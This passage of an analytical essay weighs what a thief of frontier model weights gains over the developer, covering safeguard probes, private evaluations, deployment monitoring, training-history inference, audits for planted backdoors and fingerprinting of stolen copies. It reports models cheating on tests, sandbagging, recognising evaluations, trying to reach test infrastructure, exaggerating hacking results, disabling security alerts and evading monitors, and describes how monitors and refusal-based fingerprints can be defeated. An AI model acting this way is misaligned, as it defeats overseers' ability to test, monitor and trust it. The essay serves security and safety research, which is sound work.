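| Older system, separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 |
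| Two separate classifiers, no probe | 27.8% | 8.8 |
| Probe and separate classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 |

An earlier Anthropic paper reported that the older system added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If that figure applies here, the system with a probe adds less than 1% and the one without a probe about 6%. A large developer would notice the difference but could sustain it, at least for the months it took to replace a compromised model. The system without a probe is somewhat weaker. Expert testers outside the payment scheme found ways to get past it on all the questions, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

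Replacing the model is the most thorough remedy, and developers do this often anyway. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. But a new version isn't necessarily a very different network. Tsatsos's probes worked almost as well on further-trained versions of a model as on the original, so a stolen copy could remain a fairly good guide to a successor from the same pretraining run. A model from a new run would restore more of the developer's advantage, but it costs far more and takes much longer. The developer would also have to withdraw the old model, which customers may have built products on.

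In an emergency, the developer could send sensitive requests to an older model, as Anthropic already does with requests that its classifiers block, while it trained and tested new probes. Meanwhile, it could ban suspicious accounts and search its usage logs. The revised system card for Fable 5 shows that Anthropic can act quickly, since it changed one of the model's safeguards within days of release.

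All of this assumes the developer knows about the theft. A state that copied the weights unnoticed could study them for months while the service ran unchanged. The developer could get some protection against an undiscovered theft by retraining probes on a regular schedule and always sending a random sample of traffic to a separate classifier. Both measures cost much less than replacing the model.

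### If the thief also has the files

A thief who takes the developer's files along with the weights gets probes that work on the stolen copy and the labelled examples used to train them. This makes no difference to thieves who only want to run the model themselves.

A thief who wants to police other users gains more, because they get a finished detector and the expert-labelled data behind it rather than only a published design. That might save a state laboratory several months, mostly of collecting examples and testing for false alarms. The laboratory would still need to choose new thresholds for its own users and train new probes for subjects the developer never tried to block.

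The theft does the most damage to the developer's live service. Any protection that came from keeping the instance secret is gone, and the thief no longer has to guess what the developer counts as harmful. Retraining on the same labelled examples would help little, because the thief has those too. The developer would need new examples, preferably from people who hadn't worked on the old set, which could extend the work from days to months.

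The damage depends on where the developer stored its second classifier. If the classifier's weights were on the same system as the probes, a single break-in could expose both stages of the defence, and the developer would have to rebuild both. If they were stored elsewhere, the developer could send all traffic through the classifier on the day it discovered the theft. Anthropic's 2024 plan to divide its systems by type of asset would help only if it put probes and classifiers in different compartments, and a company that thinks of them all as "safeguards" might easily store them together.

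## Evaluation data and deployment monitoring

The labelled attacks used to build a probe are a small part of what a developer knows about its model's behaviour. The developer learns much more by testing the model before release and monitoring how people use it afterwards.

Evaluation data is the material a developer uses to test a model, and the results. It includes private test questions, grading rules, expert baselines (the scores human specialists got on the same tasks), and records from red teams, who attack a model to find its faults. Anyone with the weights can get the model's answer to any question, but the weights don't show which questions are worth asking or whether an answer is right.

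### What test records add to the weights

If a stolen model writes a long answer to a question about virology, a thief without a virologist can't tell whether it is correct. A developer that has paid virologists to grade hundreds of such answers knows roughly how often the model is right and what mistakes it tends to make. Human baselines also help in interpreting scores. A score of 60% on hard biology questions would be alarming if specialists averaged 40%, but much less so if they averaged 90%.

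Low scores are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have set the task up badly, or the model may have held back. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives two examples. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could time rare harmful actions well, but thought it had failed to get the model's best performance and lost confidence in the result. In another test, which gives the model a harmful side task, Opus 4.6 did worse than earlier models in some settings, and Anthropic was confident the drop was real. Someone with only the scores couldn't tell these cases apart.

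Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests and had a model grade them for refusals and deliberate underperformance. The transcripts came from the final version of Opus 4.6, a version trained to be helpful without refusing, and two partly trained versions that a thief wouldn't have.

A score can also hide a broken test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. The score would show only a failed task, but the transcript shows that the task was impossible and that the model will go to great lengths to cheat, which anyone planning to run it unsupervised would want to know. AISI also built an automated detector for cheating and checked it against cases people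 had identified by hand. A thief could build a detector too, but would first have to find and label the cases.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its analyses of Claude Mythos 5's internals indicated that the model was aware some reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. To check such an interpretation, interpretability researchers need transcripts in which they already know what the model did. A thief can compute the activations from the stolen weights but has to collect the transcripts. A feature's label is a poor substitute for these transcripts, as Anthropic's experiment with the two "green" features showed.

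### How far public tools replace private tests

Much of the software for testing models is public. AISI offers a free toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it released parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. In Petri, which Anthropic made public in October 2025, one model plays the user and simulates tools in long conversations with the model being tested, and a model then grades the transcripts. Auditors can practise on AuditBench, a public set of models with hidden behaviours planted in them.

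Anthropic has also published advice on designing sound tests. It recommends checking AI graders against human experts and testing long conversations as well as single questions, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It also wants developers to document the exact set-up, because results can change with something as minor as the arrangement of the answer options.

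Even results for particular models are sometimes public. The security company Gray Swan compares leading models on 17 criteria, including how often they cheat to raise their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 4.1% across 25 test scenarios, and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*. Someone with a stolen copy of Fable 5.2 would learn from these figures that it cheats fairly rarely, but not which tasks lead it to cheat.

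The main data without a public substitute are expert-written questions in dangerous fields, expert-graded answers to them, and a record of how the exact stolen checkpoint fails. A state laboratory can hire specialists to replace the first two. A criminal group mostly wants to know whether the model helps it steal, which it can find out by using the model.

A thief also wouldn't learn much by running some of the private tests on a stolen copy. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score so well on them that the tests no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

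### Why developers keep questions private

Public questions leak into training data. Models learn from text on the web, and people post test questions there, often with the answers. Suppose a fraction *c* of a test has leaked and the model has memorised the answers. If *p* is its accuracy on questions it hasn't seen, then

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, a model that can really solve half the questions scores 0.65. Actual leaks usually have smaller effects. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), a team led by Scale AI wrote new problems to match a popular public set. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while many of the strongest did about equally well on both.

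Leakage of test questions into training data is a bigger problem for the developer than for a thief. A stolen checkpoint has finished training, so a test published afterwards can't have leaked into it, and the thief can use each new public test as if it were private. The developer keeps training new models on recent text, so if a thief posted the private questions online, the developer would have to replace them or risk inflated scores for every later model. That could harm the developer more than having the questions helped the thief.

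### Models that recognise tests

A private question is less useful if the model can recognise it as part of a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune (October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and quoted its reply to safety researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

By April 2026, Anthropic was also measuring how often models recognised tests without showing it in their written output. It found internal signs of this in about 29% of Claude Mythos Preview's behavioural test transcripts. Written comments about being tested were about 30% more common than with Claude Opus 4.6, but according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of those results, Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and changes in their wording. In June, Anthropic described the rates for Mythos 5 as significant and did not treat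 the model's written reasoning as a complete record.

The highest figure, 96%, comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It is the share of cases in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The 29% and 96% figures are not directly comparable because the tests and the ways of measuring recognition differ. Still, OpenAI also reports that its models get better at recognizing tests with each generation.

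Developers have used interpretability to find out whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition in the model's activations, suppressed them and observed its behaviour. If a model behaves worse after the change, some of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of change increased deception more than it had in earlier models. This evidence isn't conclusive, because suppressing a pattern may also disrupt other things the model uses it for.

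A thief can repeat the experiment on a stolen copy, and may want to do so to avoid underestimating it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models could "sandbag", or temporarily underperform in tests of dangerous abilities. A model that did this might also do it in the thief's tests. The developer's records might show which tests the model had recognised, which would save the thief some of the work of repeating the experiment.

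A developer needs usage logs to find out how well tests predict real behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six OpenAI models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real situations taken from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

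These models did worse in tests than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. They may have done worse because they often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in their input. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but without the logs OpenAI would have thought its models less careful than they were.

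A thief doesn't have those logs. The nearest public substitute may be *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which studied 8,600 real programming sessions, some of them from a public dataset. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of sessions. Those rates are a useful starting point for someone with a stolen programming model, though the copy's own rates could be quite different. After using the copy for a few weeks, the thief will have their own logs.

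### A hacking campaign that monitoring caught

Developers use deployment monitoring to find and stop misuse of their services. It includes keeping usage logs, investigating and banning suspicious accounts, and responding to incidents. Much of the initial review is automated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that one language model is now commonly used to review another's actions, written reasoning, or both.

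Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes how the company detected suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

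Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators had presented the work as legitimate security testing and split it into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting login details that didn't work.

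Anthropic's monitoring detected the group too late to protect the first victims, but Anthropic then banned the accounts and gained examples for improving its classifiers. If the group had run Claude on its own servers, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and no logs to identify the targets, so the victims would have had to discover the break-ins themselves.

In a reply published in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic's monitoring has detected potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons, and that the company blocked them. He also says that its strict classifiers flag enough legitimate requests to annoy biologists and cost Anthropic business. A thief who runs the model without those classifiers has neither problem.

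### Is monitoring an advantage over a thief?

A thief can't copy the developer's monitoring, as developers sometimes note, but most thieves have no use for it. Monitoring protects the developer's service from its customers, and a thief who runs the model privately is both the operator and the customer. A state that let others use its copy would need monitoring, but would have to build it from its own logs.

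After a theft, the developer can still tell banks, hospitals or police how it has seen criminals use its model, which may help them recognise an attack that comes from a stolen copy. But if a hacking group obtained a copy and closed its accounts with the developer, the group's activity would disappear from the developer's logs, and recorded misuse would fall even if the group kept misusing the model.

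A thief who also took the monitoring records would learn which kinds of activity investigators had noticed. This matters only to someone who still uses the live service. A state might value customers' conversations more for intelligence about companies and officials than for information about the model.

Monitoring inside the company has more to do with preventing a theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security among the measures meant to block harm from the company's own use of its models. The same part covers sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, and automated review of what the models have done. If this monitoring is weak, a theft is more likely to succeed or go unnoticed.

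There is some evidence that Anthropic's monitoring is weak. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

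Outsiders can't check the withheld examples. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. However, Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, though it could have redacted or vetoed it. METR (2026) had also seen non-public evidence when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in March, so its reviewers had some experience comparing the public and private versions.

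Public evidence makes METR's judgement quite believable. Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice that its bioweapons classifiers weren't running on contractors' traffic. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report also discloses an instance of unrestricted and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these failures.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Infobae mentions an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications too. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

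None of this changes what the stolen weights can do. METR's finding is a reason to think theft somewhat more likely and to be less confident that the developer would notice it. A thief who saw the withheld examples might also learn where monitoring had failed, which would be most useful in a second break-in.

### Two groups with the same weights

Suppose two groups hold identical weights for a frontier model. Each has 20 capable researchers and enough chips to run the model, but no probes, usage logs or training history. One group also has the developer's complete test records.

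On the first day, a group with only the weights and a group that also has the developer's evaluation records can both use the model for programming or hacking, and both can start fine-tuning it. The records include the prompts, tools and time limits the developer used in its tests. They don't make the model more capable, but the group that has them can soon get good performance on hard tasks. The group without them has to experiment, and may at first mistake a poor set-up for a weak model.

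Public tests would give the group without records a fair picture of the model's general abilities in about a week. Rare failures take longer to find. If a failure occurs in a fraction *q* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

It takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once if it occurs in 2% of runs, and about 3,000 if it occurs once in 1,000 runs.

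Running the model 3,000 times is easy, but grading the answers is slow. If an expert needs 15 minutes for each, grading takes 750 hours, or nearly four weeks' work for five experts, in a single subject. The group could have the stolen model do most of the grading, as long as people checked a sample. But if the model gets a point of virology wrong in an answer, it may well make the same mistake when it grades that answer.

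| Task | Weights and test records | Weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, such as programming | First day | First day |
| Overview of the model's abilities | First day | About a week |
| Good set-up for hard tasks | First few days | Most of the month, by trial and error |
| Rare failures in a specialist subject | Known where the developer tested | About a month per subject for five experts |
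| Checking a fine-tuned version | Rerun the developer's tests | Use public tests or write new ones |

The timings are rough guesses, and a stronger model would shorten many of them by doing more of the work. By the end of the month, the group without records would probably have caught up on tasks it used the model for every day. It would still be behind on the model's abilities it rarely used or couldn't grade, and would know less about which internal readings to trust.

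The records describe the original checkpoint, and fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour, so the group that has them would need to repeat the important tests. If the developer's tests had missed a dangerous behaviour, or the model had recognised that it was being tested, the group might trust the results too much. Neither group would know how the copy behaved with large numbers of real users.

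The records might save a state laboratory a few weeks in subjects where it already had specialists, and a few months where it had to recruit them. A criminal group might gain more in one respect, because it could identify the tasks the model did reliably even if it lacked the expertise to judge the results. It would gain little for fraud, because it could see for itself whether the model worked.

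Some of the records would be dangerous even in the hands of people who had no copy of the model. For example, a set of answers about biological weapons is a source of expert advice if experts have marked which answers are correct. Developers should protect such material at least as strictly as the weights and store it separately, even if they share less sensitive tests with outside researchers.

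## Knowledge of how the model was trained

Test records show how a model behaves but often not why. The explanation is more likely to be in the developer's record of how it trained the model, which includes the data, the rewards, the earlier checkpoints, the faults staff found and the fixes they tried. A thief might try to infer this history from the weights, since they are the product of it. Researchers have had some success at this, but mostly with small, narrow changes to a model, and mostly when they had the weights from both before and after the change.

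### Tracing a fault to its cause

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a developer uses its records. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI later found from usage logs that the mentions were concentrated among people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

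OpenAI used the logs to narrow the search and found the cause in its training records. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, and the reward for the Nerdy style scored those with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to answers outside that setting. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, though most of those mentions were legitimate.

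Someone who had stolen GPT-5.5 would have noticed the goblins quickly and could have suppressed them with a written instruction. OpenAI did the same, because it had found the cause only after that model's training began. Without reward scores to compare, the thief could only have guessed at the cause. This hardly matters for goblins but matters more for a fault that appears rarely, because a developer that finds a badly designed reward can work out what else it might have encouraged and look for that.

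Earlier checkpoints help a developer find when a fault arose. If a behaviour is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, the cause probably lies in the training between them. A developer with 1,000 checkpoints can find that interval by repeatedly halving the range, which means testing only about ten of them, as long as the behaviour persists once it has appeared.

Training records also help researchers decide whether to believe an interpretability tool's output. A natural language autoencoder is a model trained to describe activations in words. According to *Natural language autoencoders*, the tool helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. Its descriptions suggested that the model took an English-speaking user for a foreigner. That was only a guess until researchers found that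 the data contained prompts translated into English, paired with replies still in the original language.

Such guesses can be badly wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes training the tool on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, starting from entirely implausible descriptions. The finished tool rebuilt activations from its descriptions nearly as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accuracy at rebuilding activations is therefore poor evidence that the descriptions are true. A thief could train the same kind of tool on stolen weights but would have no records to check it against.

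### What two checkpoints reveal

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other:

*δ* = *h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)

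They averaged *δ* over the passages at each of the first five tokens. The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the average difference usually indicated what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added this average to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about how to bake a cake.

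The experiment covered 33 models fine-tuned from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had these readings and could send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned versions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. With the readings alone, it identified the subject for 82%. An agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

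These models were unusually easy to interpret because each was trained on a single theme and apparently learned to keep that theme slightly active all the time. When the training data included an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer identify the theme reliably. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Most of a frontier model's fine-tuning is presumably broad, so a thief would probably learn little about it this way.

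Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, did better with mixed data by comparing the models' outputs. A language model gives every possible next token *v* a score, *ℓ*(*v*), and their method looks at how fine-tuning changed it:

Δ(*v*) = *ℓ*(*v*, fine-tuned) − *ℓ*(*v*, original)

Suppose that after "The train was late because", the original model gives "cake" a score of −4 and the fine-tuned model gives it −1. Neither model is likely to choose the word, but the rise of 3 suggests that the new training involved cake. The method counts which tokens' scores rise most often across many unrelated texts. It beat the activation method at every tested mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

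Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find text that could replace the training data. Call the weights before and after fine-tuning *θ*₀ and *θ*₁, and let *g*(*x*) be the change to the weights that a training step on text *x* would cause. The method searches a public collection for a set of texts *B* that makes this sum large:

Σ *g*(*x*) · (*θ*₁ − *θ*₀), over all *x* in *B*

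Training on those texts should push the weights in the direction the real training did. The texts have to be chosen as a set. Picking the best individual matches gave a worse result than picking at random, probably because the matches were too similar to each other.

One test of the method used GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model, fine-tuned to sort news stories into four categories. A new copy of GPT-2 medium, trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages labelled by the fine-tuned model, sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 65% when trained on random passages and 88% when trained on the real data. The gain was smaller for judging film reviews, where accuracy was 55% with random passages, 64% with selected ones and 81% with the real data.

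They also tried the method on a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained to predict web text. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 3.3 with random passages, 2.3 with selected ones, and 2.0 with the real data. But the selected passages were hardly closer to the real data in vocabulary or meaning than the random ones. A thief who used the method might get a workable substitute for a small dataset without learning much about what the developer's own data contained.

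### What one checkpoint reveals

All of these methods need the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. For an open model the original is often public, but a thief who steals a closed model usually has only one checkpoint. A thief with two checkpoints, perhaps from separate break-ins, could learn something about the training between them.

The most useful second checkpoint would probably be the base model. Minder and colleagues could still identify the narrow subject a chat model had been fine-tuned on when they compared it with its base model, although the difference also included all the chat training. A thief with both models would have a fair chance of noticing a narrow change made late in training, but would learn much less about the broad training before it.

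*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) may be more useful to a thief with one checkpoint. Rane fine-tuned a model of 0.8 billion parameters 36 times on 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. A classifier then predicted the domain of models fine-tuned on datasets that were left out of its own training. Its accuracy was 61% using activations and 64% using the models' answers to 200 neutral prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was 42% using statistics about the weight changes, but with so few models that result could be luck.

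Measuring the activations or answers requires only the fine-tuned model. But the classifier was trained on other fine-tuned versions of the same original, each labelled with its domain, and making those requires the original. A thief could fine-tune the stolen checkpoint to make labelled versions, but a classifier trained on them would detect training added to that checkpoint rather than the training already in it. The five domains are also very coarse, and frontier developers are already known to train on code and mathematics.

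*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the thief's position. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that gets a model to describe its own learned behaviour. The researchers fine-tune one original model in many known ways and train the adapter on the resulting models. In one experiment, the original model already had a hidden behaviour that the researchers did not train the adapter to describe. With the adapter attached, the model described the behaviour in 8% of answers in one case and 10% in another, compared with none under direct questioning. When the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%.

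A thief can do this with one checkpoint and ask as many questions as they like, so even 8% is useful. But it is hard to tell the true answers from the invented ones.

| Study | What the method needs | What it recovers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Original and fine-tuned models | Subject of narrow fine-tuning | Broad subject of 91% of models |
| Kocher and colleagues | Outputs of both models | Words that became more likely | About a third of planted biases |
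| Morris and colleagues | Both sets of weights and some training settings | Substitute training text | 80% accuracy, against 88% with the real data |
| Rane | Fine-tuned model and labelled relatives from the same original | One of five domains | 61–64% correct |
| Shenoy and colleagues | One checkpoint and new fine-tuned versions of it | Behaviour already present | Described in 8–10% of answers |

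A thief with one checkpoint can also get the model to output fragments of its training text. None of these methods recovers the reward signals, the data the developer threw out or the fixes that failed.

### Whether a thief can trust the model

A stolen model keeps its faults, including any that its developer never found, and someone may also have altered the copy before passing it on. A criminal group that gets its copy second-hand has the most reason to worry about such changes and is the least able to check for them. A state would worry more about what the developer might have planted.

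*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an automated investigator finds planted behaviour. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some invent citations when asked for sources on AI safety, some slant policy discussions towards Russia's interests, and some hide messages in their output when they appear to be generating training data for other models. There are four versions for each behaviour, because it was planted with either example conversations or documents describing it, and the model was trained not to confess by one of two methods.

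The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals. With that tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

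Tools that read or changed activations helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations, and they made the investigator slightly worse on models given the stronger training against confession. One tool pushed the models towards honesty, but the models then confessed to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.

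Feature dictionaries gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. In one group of runs, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts with a dictionary and one of 16 without it. But with some text-only tools, the investigator found the same bias 15 times.

In another case, a model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The dictionary picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator didn't make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles. Someone who knew that training had rewarded passing automatic tests would probably have thought of cheating straight away.

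A thief can use success rates like these to estimate how much a clean audit should reassure them. If *p* is the chance that a copy has a hidden behaviour and *d* is the chance that an audit would find it, the chance that one remains after the audit finds nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 20% and *d* is 58%, the chance falls to about 10%. On the hardest group of models, *d* averaged only 22%, so the chance would fall only to 16%. Even that is optimistic for the thief, because it assumes the thief can check all ten guesses and discard the false ones.

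Shenoy's adapter reached 59% on the same benchmark, against 53% for the next-best tool in that comparison. The adapter relied on the original Llama model, so a thief with only one checkpoint would probably do worse. A better investigator than Haiku 4.5 should raise all these figures, but the best investigator a thief has may be the stolen model, which is also the model under suspicion.

### Planted faults and natural ones

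The benchmark's hidden behaviours came from deliberate, narrow training. Natural faults arise from many datasets and rewards combined, and Minder's results suggest they would leave weaker traces. On that evidence, the success rates are too optimistic for a real stolen model.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found a bias in the opposite direction. Planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model, and the damage can hide the behaviour from some tools. In one set of 19 small models, they tried to find the planted behaviour by converting intermediate activations into words. Their success correlated with how much general knowledge the model had kept (rank correlation 0.76). An undamaged frontier model might therefore be easier to read with that tool than the test models were.

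So it is hard to adjust the benchmark's figures for real models. The finding most likely to carry over is that results depend heavily on how the model acquired the behaviour, which the thief doesn't know.

Human auditors have had mixed results too. In one exercise, three of four teams found a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. In another, some models were deliberately doing badly on certain tests, and the auditors classified only one of five correctly. Shenoy and colleagues got a copy of the model from the first exercise to disclose 16 of its 52 related biases, but never the goal that connected them. A similar audit would warn a thief about some of the biases without revealing the goal behind them.

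That would be enough for a criminal group that wants convincing phishing emails, because it loses little if the model also has odd opinions about regulation. A state takes a much larger risk if it gives the model wide access to government systems. The developer can't be certain about its model either, but it can use its records to see which faults are most likely.

### If the thief takes the records too

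In a theft of both weights and files, the training history might be the most valuable file for a state laboratory. It would list the model's known faults and give clues to others. It would also show which data and rewards worked and which expensive experiments failed, which could save the laboratory many months in training its own next model. A laboratory without the chips for a large training run would save less time, and a criminal group that doesn't train models would gain little.

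The records can also be much smaller than the weights. Morris and colleagues note that a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, while its fine-tuning data may take up less than one gigabyte. A developer that watches for large transfers might notice someone copying the weights but miss someone copying the fine-tuning data.

### Recognising a stolen copy

Training history can also help the developer after a theft. The developer can test whether a public service or a model posted online is a disguised copy by looking for a fingerprint, a property that only its model and models derived from it have.

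Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of the training data as the fingerprint. A model remembers text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The developer asks how likely the suspect model finds each training text *x*, and compares this with the time *t* when its own model trained on that text:

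*r* = rank correlation of log *P*(*x*) with *t*

Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so whether a text came early or late in training should make no difference to an unrelated model. In a real copy, the correlation *r* is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it is detectable with enough texts. For *n* texts, the strength of the evidence is roughly *r*√*n*. If *r* is 0.01, 10,000 texts give a value of 1, which could easily be chance, and a million give 10, which almost certainly isn't.

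The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the chance that an unrelated model would match so well was at most one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting text. The test also indicated that the public documentation for one popular research model listed the wrong training data.

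This method still works if the thief knows about it. It also gives an exact rate of false accusations, which matters because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendants. But it can take millions of tokens of queries, and nobody has published a test on a frontier model.

If the developer has no access to the suspect model, it can test only the text the model produces. One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a few social media posts contain. Another can work with a few hundred, but the developer first has to repeat the last part of its training run several times with the data in a different order. In small-scale tests, that second version stopped working once the copy had been fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as the original training used.

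Other fingerprints require fewer resources, and some last better than others. Some developers plant a secret question that only their model answers in a particular way. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one such fingerprint, while a newer design survived. Planted questions also lose much of their value if the thief takes the file that lists them.

If the developer can inspect the suspect model's internals, it can compare them with its own model's instead. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used refusal directions as a fingerprint and correctly identified most of 76 derived models. The fingerprints survived fine-tuning and compression but were vulnerable to attacks that break refusal training, and breaking it is likely to be one of the first things a thief does. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that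 extensive fine-tuning can weaken fingerprints based on the weights, and presented a newer kind that stayed almost unchanged in every fine-tuned model tested.

Most of these tests involved ordinary changes to a model rather than a deliberate attempt to hide its origin. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that a hostile host could defeat ten recent fingerprinting schemes, most of them completely, while keeping the model useful. A match is therefore much stronger evidence that a model came from the developer's weights than a failed match is evidence that it did not.

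Fingerprints have worked against careless copying. In 2024, public testing helped show that a model called Llama3-V derived from another group's work without proper credit, and its makers withdrew it. The same year, an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to be a private one a company had shared with early customers.

A criminal group that sells access to a stolen model runs a similar risk of exposure, and a match could be the developer's first sign of the theft. If a state keeps its copy on a closed network, the developer cannot query the model or examine its text.

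## Whether the risk of theft is a reason to publish less

After a theft, a developer can retrain its probes or replace the model, but it can't recall a paper, so anyone who thinks theft is a reason to publish less has to act before a theft happens. The argument for withholding research depends on four claims: theft is likely enough to plan for, publication would give a thief a real marginal gain, withholding would deny the thief that gain, and the loss to safety research would be smaller than the harm avoided. If any of these is false for a particular item, the risk of theft is not a reason to withhold it.

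Most people who have written about whether to publish interpretability research worried that it would help people build more powerful AI sooner, whether or not anybody stole a model. Only some of their reasoning applies to theft.

### The debate about faster AI progress

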